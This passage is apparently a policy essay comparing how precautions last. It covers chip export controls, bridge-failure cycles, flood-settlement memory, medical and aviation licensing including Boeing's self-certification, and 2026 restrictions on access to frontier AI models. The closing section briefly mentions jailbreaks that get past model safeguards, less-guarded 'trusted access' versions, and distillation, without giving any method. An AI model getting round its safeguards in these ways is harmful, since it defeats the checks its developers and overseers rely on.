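Hardware has so far been easier to control than encryption. Outsiders rediscovered the mathematics of public-key encryption within a few years, but four years after the chip controls began, no Chinese company has matched Nvidia's output. Much of this difference comes from knowledge that is hard to copy. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and running a chip factory takes tacit knowledge that engineers build up over many years. Unlike someone who copies a program, someone who steals a chip design still needs that knowledge to use it.

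Chips are still easier to share than enriched uranium. A buyer of uranium has to take delivery, but a company in Shanghai can use a chip in Johor remotely. Hardware controls also do nothing about a model that has leaked or that its developer has published. And they restrict developers training the next frontier model far more than those seeking last year's capabilities, because the compute needed for a fixed level of capability keeps falling, as in the RAND model.

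Belfield names several developments that would undermine control through compute. Larger training runs might stop producing better models, better algorithms might greatly reduce the compute that developers need, or developers might learn to spread training across many distant sites. A Chinese breakthrough in chip manufacturing would also end the American chokepoint, although China could then restrict other countries' access to chips. Distributed training would be the closest parallel to the 1990s, when clustering computers helped to defeat the limits on supercomputers. The new American threshold applies to each data centre or linked group of data centres. If developers could train a frontier model on a few hundred chips in each of many unconnected data centres, each site could stay below 12 million TPP and need no licence.

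## How long bridge builders and flood settlements remembered disasters

Chip controls have existed for only four years, too short a time to show what happens to a precaution once everyone who saw the reason for it has retired or died. Bridges and floods have much longer records. Engineers have built large metal bridges for about two centuries, and historians can trace where people in the Czech lands founded villages after great floods going back to 1118.

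### Bridge failures thirty years apart

In 1977 Paul Sibly and his thesis supervisor, Alastair Walker, published a study of 143 structural accidents. They noticed that several famous bridges had failed when engineers considered their designs well established (Brady, 2013, *The 30 year failure cycle*). The gaps between those failures were 32, 28, 33 and 30 years.

| Failure | Type of bridge | What went wrong |
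| --- | --- | --- |
| Dee, England, 1847 | Cast-iron girders with wrought-iron ties | Girders twisted and buckled, and the ties added to the load on them |
| Tay, Scotland, 1879 | Truss | Designer allowed far too little for wind |
| Quebec, Canada, 1907 | Cantilever | Members in compression buckled |
| Tacoma Narrows, United States, 1940 | Suspension | Light, flexible deck moved in the wind |
| Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia, 1970 | Steel box girder | Steel plates buckled |

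Sibly and Walker argued that the engineers had followed accepted practice but had unknowingly encountered a new kind of structural behaviour. A factor that hardly matters in the first, small bridges of a type can become critical in larger ones. By then designers have forgotten the assumptions behind the design method and its limits, and one of them eventually uses it beyond those limits.

The suspension bridge is Brady's main example. Wind had destroyed suspension bridges since 1818, and John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied those failures before designing his own. He stiffened the decks with trusses and added diagonal stays to limit their movement. This worked so well that by the 1900s engineers had largely stopped worrying about wind-driven motion. They left out the stays as redundant, then gradually gave up the trusses too, to make bridges slimmer. In the late 1930s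 the decks of several new bridges began to move unexpectedly. Engineers added cables to restrain them but could not agree where the cables should go.

Leon Moisseiff nevertheless gave Tacoma Narrows a very slender deck. The span was 72 times as long as the deck was wide, more than twice the ratio of the George Washington Bridge. Each foot of deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds, compared with 31,000 on the George Washington. Tacoma Narrows collapsed in a wind of 42 miles an hour. Investigators concluded that the design had met the accepted standards of its day. The replacement bridge has stiffening trusses.

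However, the thirty years between failures do not measure how long engineers took to forget a lesson. Moisseiff could have remembered the Quebec collapse and still designed Tacoma Narrows the same way, because Quebec was a cantilever bridge that buckled. His profession had forgotten Roebling's lesson, and the Brooklyn Bridge had opened 57 years before Tacoma Narrows fell. The Forth Bridge in Scotland, which made cantilevers popular, opened only 17 years before the Quebec collapse.

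Some of the failures also had simpler causes. Henry Petroski, an engineer and historian at Duke University, writes in American Scientist (2004) that the chief consulting engineer at Quebec never visited the site. The president of the Tay inquiry called the bridge "badly designed, badly constructed, and badly maintained".

### Is there a thirty-year cycle?

Sibly and Walker offered the timing only as "a point for discussion" and accepted that it might be a coincidence. They speculated that thirty years was long enough for a communication gap to develop between generations of engineers.

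Petroski and Brady argue from individual cases, but the odds of such even spacing arising by chance can be roughly calculated. If the three middle dates had fallen at random between 1847 and 1970, the chance that every gap would be at least 28 years is (1 − 4 × 28/123)^3, or about 1 in 1,400. That would be impressive if someone had fixed the list before looking at the dates. But about 464 million different sets of five can be drawn from 143 accidents, so over 300,000 of them should be at least as evenly spaced by chance. Sibly and Walker had engineering reasons for their choice, which rules out most of those sets, but other experts choose differently. Fish (2025), in *Bridge Failures and Lessons Learnt*, gives eight historical case studies that leave out Quebec, include failures in 1967, 1980 and 1985, and do not show the thirty-year spacing.

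A forecast is a better test, and Petroski made one in 1993. According to the Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters*, he predicted that a major cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables running straight to the towers, would fail catastrophically around 2000. None had failed catastrophically by 2004, but two new footbridges had swayed alarmingly under crowds. The Passerelle Solferino in Paris closed on its opening day in 1999, and London's Millennium Bridge closed after three days in June 2000. Their designers had allowed for the downward force of footsteps but not for the small sideways force, which had never mattered in shorter and heavier bridges. As the decks began to sway, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made the swaying worse.

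This fits Sibly and Walker's mechanism well, but it isn't what Petroski had forecast, since neither footbridge was cable-stayed and neither collapsed. He counted them afterwards, writing for the steel-construction institute AISC (2006) that the London closure "could be interpreted as a major bridge failure". When a highway bridge in Minneapolis collapsed the next year, he told a reporter that 2007 "might still be in the range", according to Discover's *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of*. Brady reports that he later excluded Minneapolis because the cause was undersized connecting plates, not a new kind of behaviour. Yet Petroski (2016), in *"Good Enough" Bridges Aren't Good Enough*, used the same collapse to illustrate the cycle. The theory is hard to refute if the footbridges and Minneapolis can all count as evidence for it.

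The next failure is due around 2030, and Petroski's candidate is still the cable-stayed bridge. Some bridge will certainly fail that year, so a fair test has to specify in advance the type of bridge, the kind of failure and the years that count. Otherwise, almost any collapse could be taken to confirm the prediction. Engineers Ireland describes a set of 503 American failures, only eight of which happened during construction, as those at Quebec, Milford Haven and West Gate did. Genoa's Polcevera viaduct, which hung partly from concrete-covered stays, collapsed in 2018. A lenient test could count it as the failure due around 2000, eighteen years late, or the one due around 2030, twelve years early.

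Even a strict test would reveal little about whether such bridge failures follow a regular thirty-year cycle. If they happen at random, once every thirty years on average, the chance of at least one in a given five-year period is 15 per cent. A failure in that period would therefore favour a perfectly regular cycle over chance by only about 6.5 to 1. If any failure within seven years of 2030 counted, as Petroski's remark about 2007 would allow, the ratio would fall below 3 to 1. A decade without a failure would be evidence against the timing, but engineers might still forget the limits of their designs at irregular intervals.

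The mechanism has better support than the timing, since Sibly and Walker found warnings before every failure in their series. But collapse does not always follow warnings. *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs*, a chapter summarised by Cambridge University Press (2012), lists the conditions that Sibly found before the failures he studied: longer spans, slimmer structures, more confidence in analysis or smaller safety margins. Cable-stayed bridges met several of these conditions. Engineers first intended them for spans of up to 1,200 feet but later built them with spans of over 3,000. Their cables also shook in wind and rain, by as much as four feet from side to side on one Chinese bridge. Engineers fitted dampers and kept studying the problem. Petroski feared that the dampers would make them overconfident, but so far they seem to have heeded the warnings.

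### Where people built after seven floods

The flood evidence concerns whole communities, most of whose members had no special training. In *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019) studied 1,293 Czech towns and villages founded around the time of seven extreme floods on the river Vltava, in 1118, 1342, 1432, 1501, 1655, 1784 and 1845. Six of these were larger than a flood expected once a century, and the team added the 1501 flood because its estimated flow was extreme.

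For each flood, the researchers compared settlements founded in the 25 years before it with those founded in each of the two 25-year periods after it. Founding dates came from written records and archaeological finds. The researchers measured safety mainly by the height of a settlement's centre above the normal water level of the nearest river or stream. The Vltava basin was the test area, and the rest of the Czech Republic was the control.

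New settlements stood higher in the first generation after a flood than in the generation before it. Their height fell back to about the earlier level in the second generation and showed no significant trend in the third and fourth. A statistical model in which heights could rise and then fall fitted the data better than one with a straight trend (p = 0.015). The coefficient for the bend, which is negative when heights rise and then fall, was −7.23 in the Vltava basin (standard error 3.04) and −4.41 elsewhere (standard error 2.32). These coefficients are on a transformed logarithmic scale, so they do not give a difference in metres. They are only 2.4 and 1.9 standard errors from zero, so the evidence for the pattern is moderate.

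A second measure gave weaker support. Fanta and colleagues checked whether settlements lay in the zone that a once-a-century flood would cover today, but could do this for only 252 places. The share of new settlements in this zone did not differ significantly before and after floods (p = 0.505). Over the centuries, though, the share grew among settlements founded before floods, while it stayed about level or fell slightly among those founded after.

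A more serious problem is that new settlements in the control area also moved uphill after the floods, and by a larger amount. Fanta and colleagues reply that many of the same floods hit other Czech rivers. This is plausible, but it leaves the study without a clean comparison, so some other event that affected the whole country could have produced the pattern. The flood of 1655, for example, came seven years after the end of the Thirty Years' War, when people were resettling much of Bohemia. Seven floods are also a small sample, even with many villages near them, and most of the settlements date from the 17th to the 19th century, so the result depends mostly on the last three floods.

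Scarce land could explain the same return to the river even if people remembered the floods. If the first founders after a flood take the best high ground, those who come a generation later have to build lower. Fanta and colleagues acknowledge that population growth pushed people into flood zones in later centuries, and that early industry needed water. Founders may also have knowingly accepted the risk, since they needed water every day and an extreme flood came only once in several generations.

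In the Vltava basin, settlements founded after floods were built higher up in later centuries than in earlier ones. This suggests that some memory lasted, though it may only mean that later settlers were moving into the hills. Fanta and colleagues go too far when they call it "a myth" that such knowledge passes from generation to generation. They have decent evidence that caution in choosing sites faded within two generations, but they only infer the reason.

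*Floods do not sink prices, historical memory does* (2025), a study of Italian house prices, takes an approach related to the Czech study's but does not replicate it. It starts from the hypothesis that repeated floods, rather than single events, build historical memory, and it divides Italy's regions into three groups by how often they flooded between 2000 and 2023. This measure cannot easily separate memory from risk, because a buyer has good reason to pay less for a house in a region that floods often, even if nobody there remembers the last flood.

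### Keeping a lesson alive

Fanta and colleagues conclude that people have to repeat a warning about once a generation or it fades. Building rules can keep a lesson in use even when nobody remembers the disaster, because every new project has to follow them. After the box-girder collapses of 1970, Britain introduced technical approval of bridge designs and independent checking, with more scrutiny for more complex structures. Hazel McDonald, Transport Scotland's chief bridge engineer, writes in the foreword to Fish's book that engineers now take both for granted in new construction. The rules have therefore lasted about half a century, outlasting the careers of nearly everyone who worked on the bridges that fell. It is harder to show how many collapses they prevented, because nobody knows what Britain would have built without them.

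Rules can also preserve a mistake. Tacoma Narrows met the standards of its time, and footbridge designers everywhere had left out a sideways force, so a checker who shared the designers' assumptions would have approved either design. A written rule can outlast the reasons for it, as in the turnover model. Rules for new designs also don't cover the upkeep of old bridges, which far outnumber new ones. McDonald warns that many British authorities no longer employ enough experienced engineers to inspect and maintain their bridges.

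Teaching past failures is a way to pass on the reasons for rules as well as the rules themselves. UNC Charlotte, an American university, publishes case studies for engineering teachers that include the Dee Bridge, but their existence does not show that students who use them design safer bridges. Teachers also need prompt reports. *Learning from failure*, from Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE), points out that a 2010 official report on a 2005 railway tunnel collapse did not become public until 2023. By then, an engineer who graduated in the year of the accident could have been running projects. A confidential British scheme called CROSS now collects reports of near misses as well as disasters, an idea borrowed from aviation. It gives engineers examples to learn from before a bridge falls, but someone still has to act on them. Fish notes that warning signs were clearly visible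 on a Miami footbridge before it collapsed in 2018.

A working flood warning system may reduce the need for memory. *Socio-meteorology* (2021) models a community whose readiness for floods depends on both its memory of past floods and its trust in forecasts. With memory alone, readiness falls to zero during a long dry period. High trust in the warning system can keep people prepared even after they have completely forgotten the last flood. However, a severe flood that forecasters miss strengthens memory but damages trust. These results come from equations and still need testing on real communities.

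Physical markers and rituals have the least evidence. Fanta and colleagues mention religious traditions and flood marks on public buildings as possible ways to pass on a warning, but did not study whether either worked. Residents of Prague could see from a mark on a wall how high the river had risen there, but the founder of a village upstream could not use that mark to decide where to build. Fanta and colleagues think people often understood the need for higher ground but did not know exactly where the flood zone ended.

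Repetition helps people remember words. *The rising of collective forgetting and cultural selectivity in inventors and physicists* (2020) cites earlier research in which repetitive children's songs and counting rhymes helped preserve memories across generations. But people can memorize a warning and still build by the river, as some of the Czech founders may have done.

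## Licensing in medicine and aviation

A licence reserves an activity for people who have passed a test, and the authority that grants it can revoke it. This control does not rely on people remembering a disaster. The US Supreme Court upheld this kind of restriction in 1889, when it let West Virginia stop a doctor, Frank Dent, from practising because the state did not accept his diploma. State medical licensing has lasted about five generations since then. It is harder to establish whether it still protects patients as well as it protects doctors.

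### How licensing spread

In the 1950s about 5 per cent of American workers needed a licence to do their jobs. By 2015 nearly a quarter had one, according to Brookings. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2020) puts the share at 4.5 per cent in the 1950s and 22.3 per cent in 2016. A 2006 telephone survey found 29 per cent, but the Minneapolis Fed notes that this included federal and local licences, which the older data left out. Kleiner and Vorotnikov estimate just over 19 per cent, about four times the 1950s share.

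The Cato Institute attributes most of this growth to new laws rather than to a larger share of people working as doctors or teachers. Danger to the public does not explain the growth well either. In 2015 the White House estimated that more than 1,100 occupations needed a licence in at least one state, but fewer than 60 needed one in all fifty. Only one state licensed florists, and others would probably have done the same if unqualified florists endangered the public.

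People who already hold a licence have good reason to defend licensing. Kleiner and Krueger (2010) estimated in *The Prevalence and Effects of Occupational Licensing* that licensing raises wages by about 15 per cent, roughly as much as unions do. New requirements commonly exempt people already in the occupation, who then face less competition without taking the new test. Each customer loses too little to campaign against these requirements.

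Some of that 15 per cent could be payment for better work. But the Mercatus Center's *Changes in Occupational Licensing Burdens across States* cites a consensus among economists that licensing has little or no effect on quality or safety. An average across all licensed jobs, however, reveals little about those in which mistakes kill people. A study by the economist D. Mark Anderson and colleagues found that when American states and cities began to license midwives between 1900 and 1940, the change reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7 per cent.

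### Medicine tests entrants better than practitioners

Around 1900, many American medical schools were small businesses that admitted almost anyone who could pay. The educator Abraham Flexner visited all 155 schools in the United States and Canada for the Carnegie Foundation. His 1910 report described schools with no proper laboratories and hardly any patients for students to learn from. State licensing boards increasingly turned away graduates of the worst schools, so those schools could no longer offer students a way into practice. The United States had about 160 medical schools in 1904, 85 in 1920 and 66 in 1935.

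Flexner gets more credit for this than he deserves, because the American Medical Association had already begun rating schools and weak ones were closing before his report. The reform also did harm that its supporters rarely considered, because five of the seven Black medical schools closed at a time when few other schools admitted Black students.

The entry standard for doctors has held up for over a century. A new doctor needs a medical degree, a pass in a three-part national examination and, in general, at least a year of supervised hospital work. But a licence is much weaker evidence of competence in a doctor who qualified thirty years ago, because states usually require only some further courses, not another examination. In 2005 Niteesh Choudhry and colleagues reviewed 62 evaluations of how doctors' knowledge and performance varied with years in practice. Just over half found a decline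 on every measure, and very few found any improvement. Some of the difference between older and younger doctors may reflect better training for the younger ones, but that doesn't help the older doctors' patients.

Requiring American internists to be re-examined every ten years had little measurable effect on their care in two studies published in 2014. In 1990 their specialist board, a private body separate from the state licence, began issuing certificates that expired after ten years, while doctors certified earlier kept theirs for life. Both studies compared doctors who had to recertify with doctors who did not. One looked only at those certified just before or just after the change. It found no significant difference in avoidable hospital admissions, although costs grew slightly more slowly among patients of doctors who had to recertify. The other compared internists at four veterans'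 hospitals, whenever they had certified, and found no difference on ten measures of care. An examination every ten years may be too infrequent and too far removed from daily practice to matter, and it would be slow to catch skills lost through disuse, including disuse caused by reliance on AI.

Boards also make little use of their power to take licences away. The campaign group Public Citizen identified 10,672 doctors whose hospitals had restricted or withdrawn their right to work there between 1990 and 2009. State boards had taken no action against 55 per cent of them. David Studdert and colleagues found that 1 per cent of American doctors were responsible for 32 per cent of paid malpractice claims over ten years. Claims are an imperfect measure of harm, since surgeons face more of them than psychiatrists do, but removing a small number of dangerous doctors would probably help patients more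 than making entry a little harder for everyone.

### What happened when nurses did doctors' work

In 1965 the University of Colorado began training nurse practitioners, nurses who take on some of the work of doctors. They now complete graduate training, and more than half of the states let them diagnose patients and prescribe drugs without a doctor's supervision. Medical associations have fought many of these laws. The laws relax the rules and give many more people the authority to practice, but patient outcomes are a better guide than either change to whether licensing has decayed.

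In the best-known trial, Mary Mundinger and colleagues at Columbia University followed 1,316 patients in New York whom they had randomly assigned to a nurse practitioner or a doctor for primary care. The nurses had the same authority as the doctors. After six months the two groups reported similar health, and tests of patients with diabetes and asthma showed no significant difference. Patients with high blood pressure did slightly better with the nurses. A 2018 Cochrane review combined 18 randomised trials from several countries and concluded that patients treated by trained nurses probably end up as healthy as those treated by doctors, or healthier. Most such trials are too small and short to detect rare missed diagnoses.

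Changes in state law provide larger samples. Kleiner and colleagues found in 2016 that a routine child check-up cost 3 to 16 per cent less where nurse practitioners could work more independently. They detected no change in infant mortality or malpractice insurance premiums. Both are crude measures of the quality of a check-up, though a large increase in serious errors should have raised premiums.

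In emergency care, by contrast, the economists David Chan and Yiqun Chen found that nurse practitioners did worse than doctors on average. They studied veterans' emergency departments, where the number of nurse practitioners on duty varied from day to day for reasons unrelated to how sick the patients were. Treatment by a nurse practitioner instead of a doctor lengthened the visit by 11 per cent and raised preventable hospital admissions over the next month by 20 per cent. But skill varied so much within each profession that a randomly chosen nurse practitioner outperformed a randomly chosen doctor 38 per cent of the time.

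These results justify letting nurse practitioners provide routine primary care but being more cautious about letting them handle emergencies. They also suggest that licensing rules reserved some work for doctors long after others could do it safely. As with recombinant DNA, looser rules do not necessarily mean a regime has decayed.

### Safer flights on busier routes

Airlines carried about 310 million passengers worldwide in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019. If the risk per passenger had stayed constant, deaths would have risen about fifteenfold. The risk did not stay constant, and Arnold Barnett, a management scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has tracked how it changed.

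| Period | Boardings per passenger death, worldwide |
| --- | --- |
| 1968–77 | 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

MIT News summarises this as flying becoming about twice as safe each decade, and 39 times safer overall. These rates imply about 890 deaths a year for 1970's traffic and about 330 for 2019's. The risk per passenger therefore fell faster than passenger numbers grew, which Weinberg had thought nuclear power would also need to achieve. Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement* notes that the risk was 42 per cent lower in the latest period than in the previous one, even though the latest period included both 737 MAX crashes.

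American airlines improved even more. In the late 1990s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them, set a target of cutting the death rate by 80 per cent by 2007. Barnett's slides, published by NEXTOR (2019), show that the risk fell by 98 per cent, from one death per 2.2 million boardings in 1994–96 to one per 127.2 million in 2007–15. Fatal crashes are so rare that a single one can change these figures substantially. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people, and a period that included that collision would show a much higher death rate.

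Better machines explain part of the improvement, since engines became more reliable and new instruments warned pilots of mountains and other aircraft. But in 2008–15, according to the same slides, passengers faced a risk of 1 in 20 million per boarding in the richest countries and 1 in a million in the least developed ones. Airlines everywhere buy from the same few manufacturers, so aircraft alone are unlikely to account for a twentyfold gap, even if poor countries fly older planes into worse airports. Flying can also be safe in a country without a long tradition of rich-country aviation. Barnett later placed China in the lowest-risk group, according to MIT News, alongside the United States, Japan and the European Union.

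### How aviation learns from its mistakes

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes in the United States. It has been fully independent of the transportation department, which includes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), since 1975, so it can criticise the FAA as freely as it criticises airlines. It cannot write rules, and the law bars courts from using its reports as evidence in damages suits. These arrangements give it less reason to protect anyone and make it easier to concentrate on causes.

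Investigators also learn from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's. The FAA responded by funding a confidential reporting scheme, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. NASA removes their names before sharing the report, so pilots don't have to admit mistakes to the FAA, which can suspend them.

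Airlines now share data automatically as well. The FAA told a House committee that airlines had volunteered more than 30 million flight records. Such records can reveal a dangerous pattern before anyone reports it, but they help only if someone acts on them. Before the 2025 collision, official data included over 15,000 cases in about three years of airliners and helicopters coming too close together near the same airport, yet nobody had moved the helicopter route.

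American airline captains must also keep proving their skill. Under the traditional rules, they must pass a proficiency check every year and complete either another check or simulator training in between. A simulator can reproduce an engine fire, which most pilots will never experience, so it provides the kind of training that stopped the decline in the earlier turnover model. Simulator sessions also test the job much more closely than the internists' written examination does.

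Commercial incentives also support aviation safety. A manufacturer loses orders if its aircraft seem unsafe. A crash frightens passengers away from rival airlines too, so even airlines that compete fiercely on price gain from sharing information about hazards. But competition can also lead a manufacturer to rush, as the 737 MAX showed.

### Boeing as its own inspector

The FAA has to approve each new aircraft design, but for over fifty years it has relied on manufacturers' employees for some of this work, as regulators in other countries do. Until 2005, the FAA appointed individual engineers as its representatives, and they dealt regularly with an FAA contact. Under the new system, Boeing appointed and managed its own unit of about 1,500 representatives. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites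 a former Boeing engineer who worked under both systems. According to the engineer, representatives under the old system knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. The engineer thought the new system lacked this check.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made its nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down automatically. MCAS could act on a reading from one sensor, and Boeing did not tell pilots it existed. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, which crashed into the sea. On 10 March 2019, the same sequence brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight six minutes after take-off. The two crashes killed 346 people on board.

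Regulators had seen little of MCAS. In 2013 the FAA had delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. About 45 FAA employees oversaw the 1,500 representatives. In a simulator, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Several representatives knew about this test, but none told the FAA, because no rule required them to. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

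The House committee's staff concluded that aviation's excellent record had made Boeing and the FAA complacent, which is what Kneese had warned about in nuclear power. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, unions representing the agency's engineers and inspectors had warned that a company under financial pressure would not always judge its own designs correctly.

Democratic staff wrote the House report, and others judged the system less harshly. In January 2020, an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary defended delegation as an effective part of a very safe system. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. This is not reassuring, because it means the process could approve a dangerous design even when everyone followed it. The office also found that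 Boeing's unit did not ensure its staff were independent enough.

The supply chain had a similar weakness. A licensed repair shop in Florida had rebuilt the faulty Lion Air sensor. The FAA revoked the shop's certificate a year after the crash because it concluded that the shop had not kept proper records since 2009. For nearly ten years, customers who relied on the licence would have wrongly believed that the shop met the required standard.

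### What the FAA has handed back

In December 2020, Congress passed an act that required extensive changes to delegation and made it illegal to put undue pressure on the representatives, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. The act also required manufacturers to adopt formal systems for managing safety risks.

Boeing's culture changed more slowly. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and its workers on safety, as Koenig (2024) reported. Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024) adds that Boeing had restructured its unit, but managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings used to decide layoffs. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations,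 44 of which were for Boeing, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

A month before the review panel reported, a fuselage panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, and the FAA capped production of the model. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that the monthly limit has since risen from 38 aircraft to 47.

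The FAA has also returned the final inspection of finished aircraft to Boeing. It had taken over issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue them in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). After eight months, its findings and Boeing's were comparable, so the FAA has let Boeing issue all the certificates since 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

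Alternating weeks was a sensible trial because it compared Boeing's inspectors with the government's on the same production lines. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing results, and eight months is less than one generation of staff, so the trial cannot show how strict Boeing's inspectors will be in 2035. It also tested airworthiness certification of finished aircraft, whereas the MAX crashes resulted from a flaw in the approved design.

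The FAA has so far kept more of the design work for itself. It certified the smaller MAX-7 in August 2026 after almost a decade of review, and the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and crew alerts. Holloway (2026) reported in *FAA certifies Boeing 737-10, clearing way for deliveries* that the largest version, the 737-10, followed in October. But the FAA had renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years in May 2025. In June 2026 the watchdog still listed two of its 14 recommendations as open, including an update to the rule under which Boeing had certified the MAX as a variant of a 1967 design.

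Pressure to approve aircraft quickly has also returned. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would simplify the approval of air taxis and similar aircraft. The FAA has the least experience with novel designs like these.

### When a licence protects the public

Licensing seems to protect people best when its failures are visible and someone other than the licence holders investigates them. A plane crash is impossible to hide, but a doctor's poor judgement usually harms one patient at a time, and often only other doctors can recognise it. This makes a medical board's job harder than an aviation regulator's, but it also makes it easier for the board to do little.

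Some boards have used their powers mainly against competitors. After dentists complained that beauticians and others were whitening teeth at low prices, North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, ordered them to stop. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that such a board has no immunity from competition law unless the state actively supervises it.

A licensing requirement is more likely to serve safety than to limit competition if it also applies to people who already hold the licence. Simulator checks apply even to a captain with thirty years' experience, who has nothing to gain from them except safety. A longer course for newcomers places no burden on existing holders and reduces their competition, so it needs stronger evidence that it improves safety.

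Even aviation has rules whose purpose is hard to judge. After a commuter plane crashed near Buffalo in 2009, killing 50 people, Congress raised the minimum flying experience for most new airline copilots from 250 hours to 1,500. Both pilots in that crash had more than 1,500 hours. The largest pilots' union credits the rule with making flying safer, while regional airlines complain that it makes pilots scarce. By the time the rule took effect in 2013, fatal airline crashes in the United States were so rare that accident data could not show whether it made flying safer.

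## Restricted release of AI models

Since April 2026, organisations have needed approval to use some of the most capable AI models, at first from the developer and later from the US government. This approval is less formal than the licensing of doctors and pilots, who must pass published tests. The main worry is hacking, because a model that can find software flaws and write exploits (programs that take advantage of those flaws) helps attackers as well as defenders.

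### GPT-2 and LLaMA

OpenAI restricted a model called GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared that people would use it to produce disinformation. It published a small version, then larger ones over the following months, and let selected partners study the model. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, OpenAI called this a "staged release" and meant it to give people time to judge the effects of each version. In August, six months after the restriction began, two recent graduates of Brown University published a copy of about the same size as the full model, which they had trained using roughly $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the full model in November.

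Meta's restriction on LLaMA failed much faster. In February 2023 the company began sending the model's weights to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later somebody posted them online. Every researcher had a complete copy, so one leak was enough to end the restriction, as in Grimes's model of secrets.

The approved users of 2026 cannot leak a model this way, because they use it through servers the developer controls and never hold the weights. Adding users therefore adds less risk than it did for LLaMA, though a user could still misuse the model or train a rival on its answers, a practice called distillation. In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects developers to counter distillation with stricter checks on customers.

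### From Anthropic's list to the White House's

In little more than three months in 2026, the government took over much of the power to decide who could use the strongest models.

| Date | Model | Who set the terms | Who could use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Selected American companies |
| 2 June | Mythos | Anthropic | A larger group, including European organisations |
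| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Any customer |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | No customers |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | Trump administration | A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | Trump administration | About 20 customers |
| July | Models in the companies' partner programmes | White House, reportedly | Partners the government approved |
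| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Any customer |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | Cybersecurity and biomedical organisations that apply successfully |

Anthropic gave its first partners access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing to find and repair flaws in important software. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, judged it a step up from earlier models in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But for at most about three weeks, Anthropic was the only company with a model this good. On 30 April AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved an average of 71.4 per cent of AISI's hardest set of tasks, against 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Today.

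OpenAI restricted its specialised hacking model, GPT-5.5-cyber, to partners in a programme called Daybreak. It also ran a "trusted access" scheme. In such schemes, a developer checks users' identities and gives them a more capable or less guarded version of a model than the public gets. RUSI reports that some security researchers did not understand what kind of access they had received or how freely they could test the model.

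On 2 June the government issued an executive order setting up a voluntary review of the most advanced models, lasting up to 30 days, before their public release. A classified threshold determines which models qualify. A week later Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, June 2026) explains that the model is in the same class as Mythos and has safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model.

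Three days after that launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it saw no simple way to comply. The order followed a disagreement over a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry thought the order had a factual basis, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

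When the government partly relented on 26 June, it released the more powerful Mythos 5 first and left Fable 5 offline. This makes sense only if officials trusted a short list of users more than safeguards. On the same day, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request, though it said the model did not cross OpenAI's own risk threshold. The company called the arrangement temporary and said this kind of government process should not become the default. Fable 5 was evidently back on sale by August, since Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares its list price with those of its rivals.

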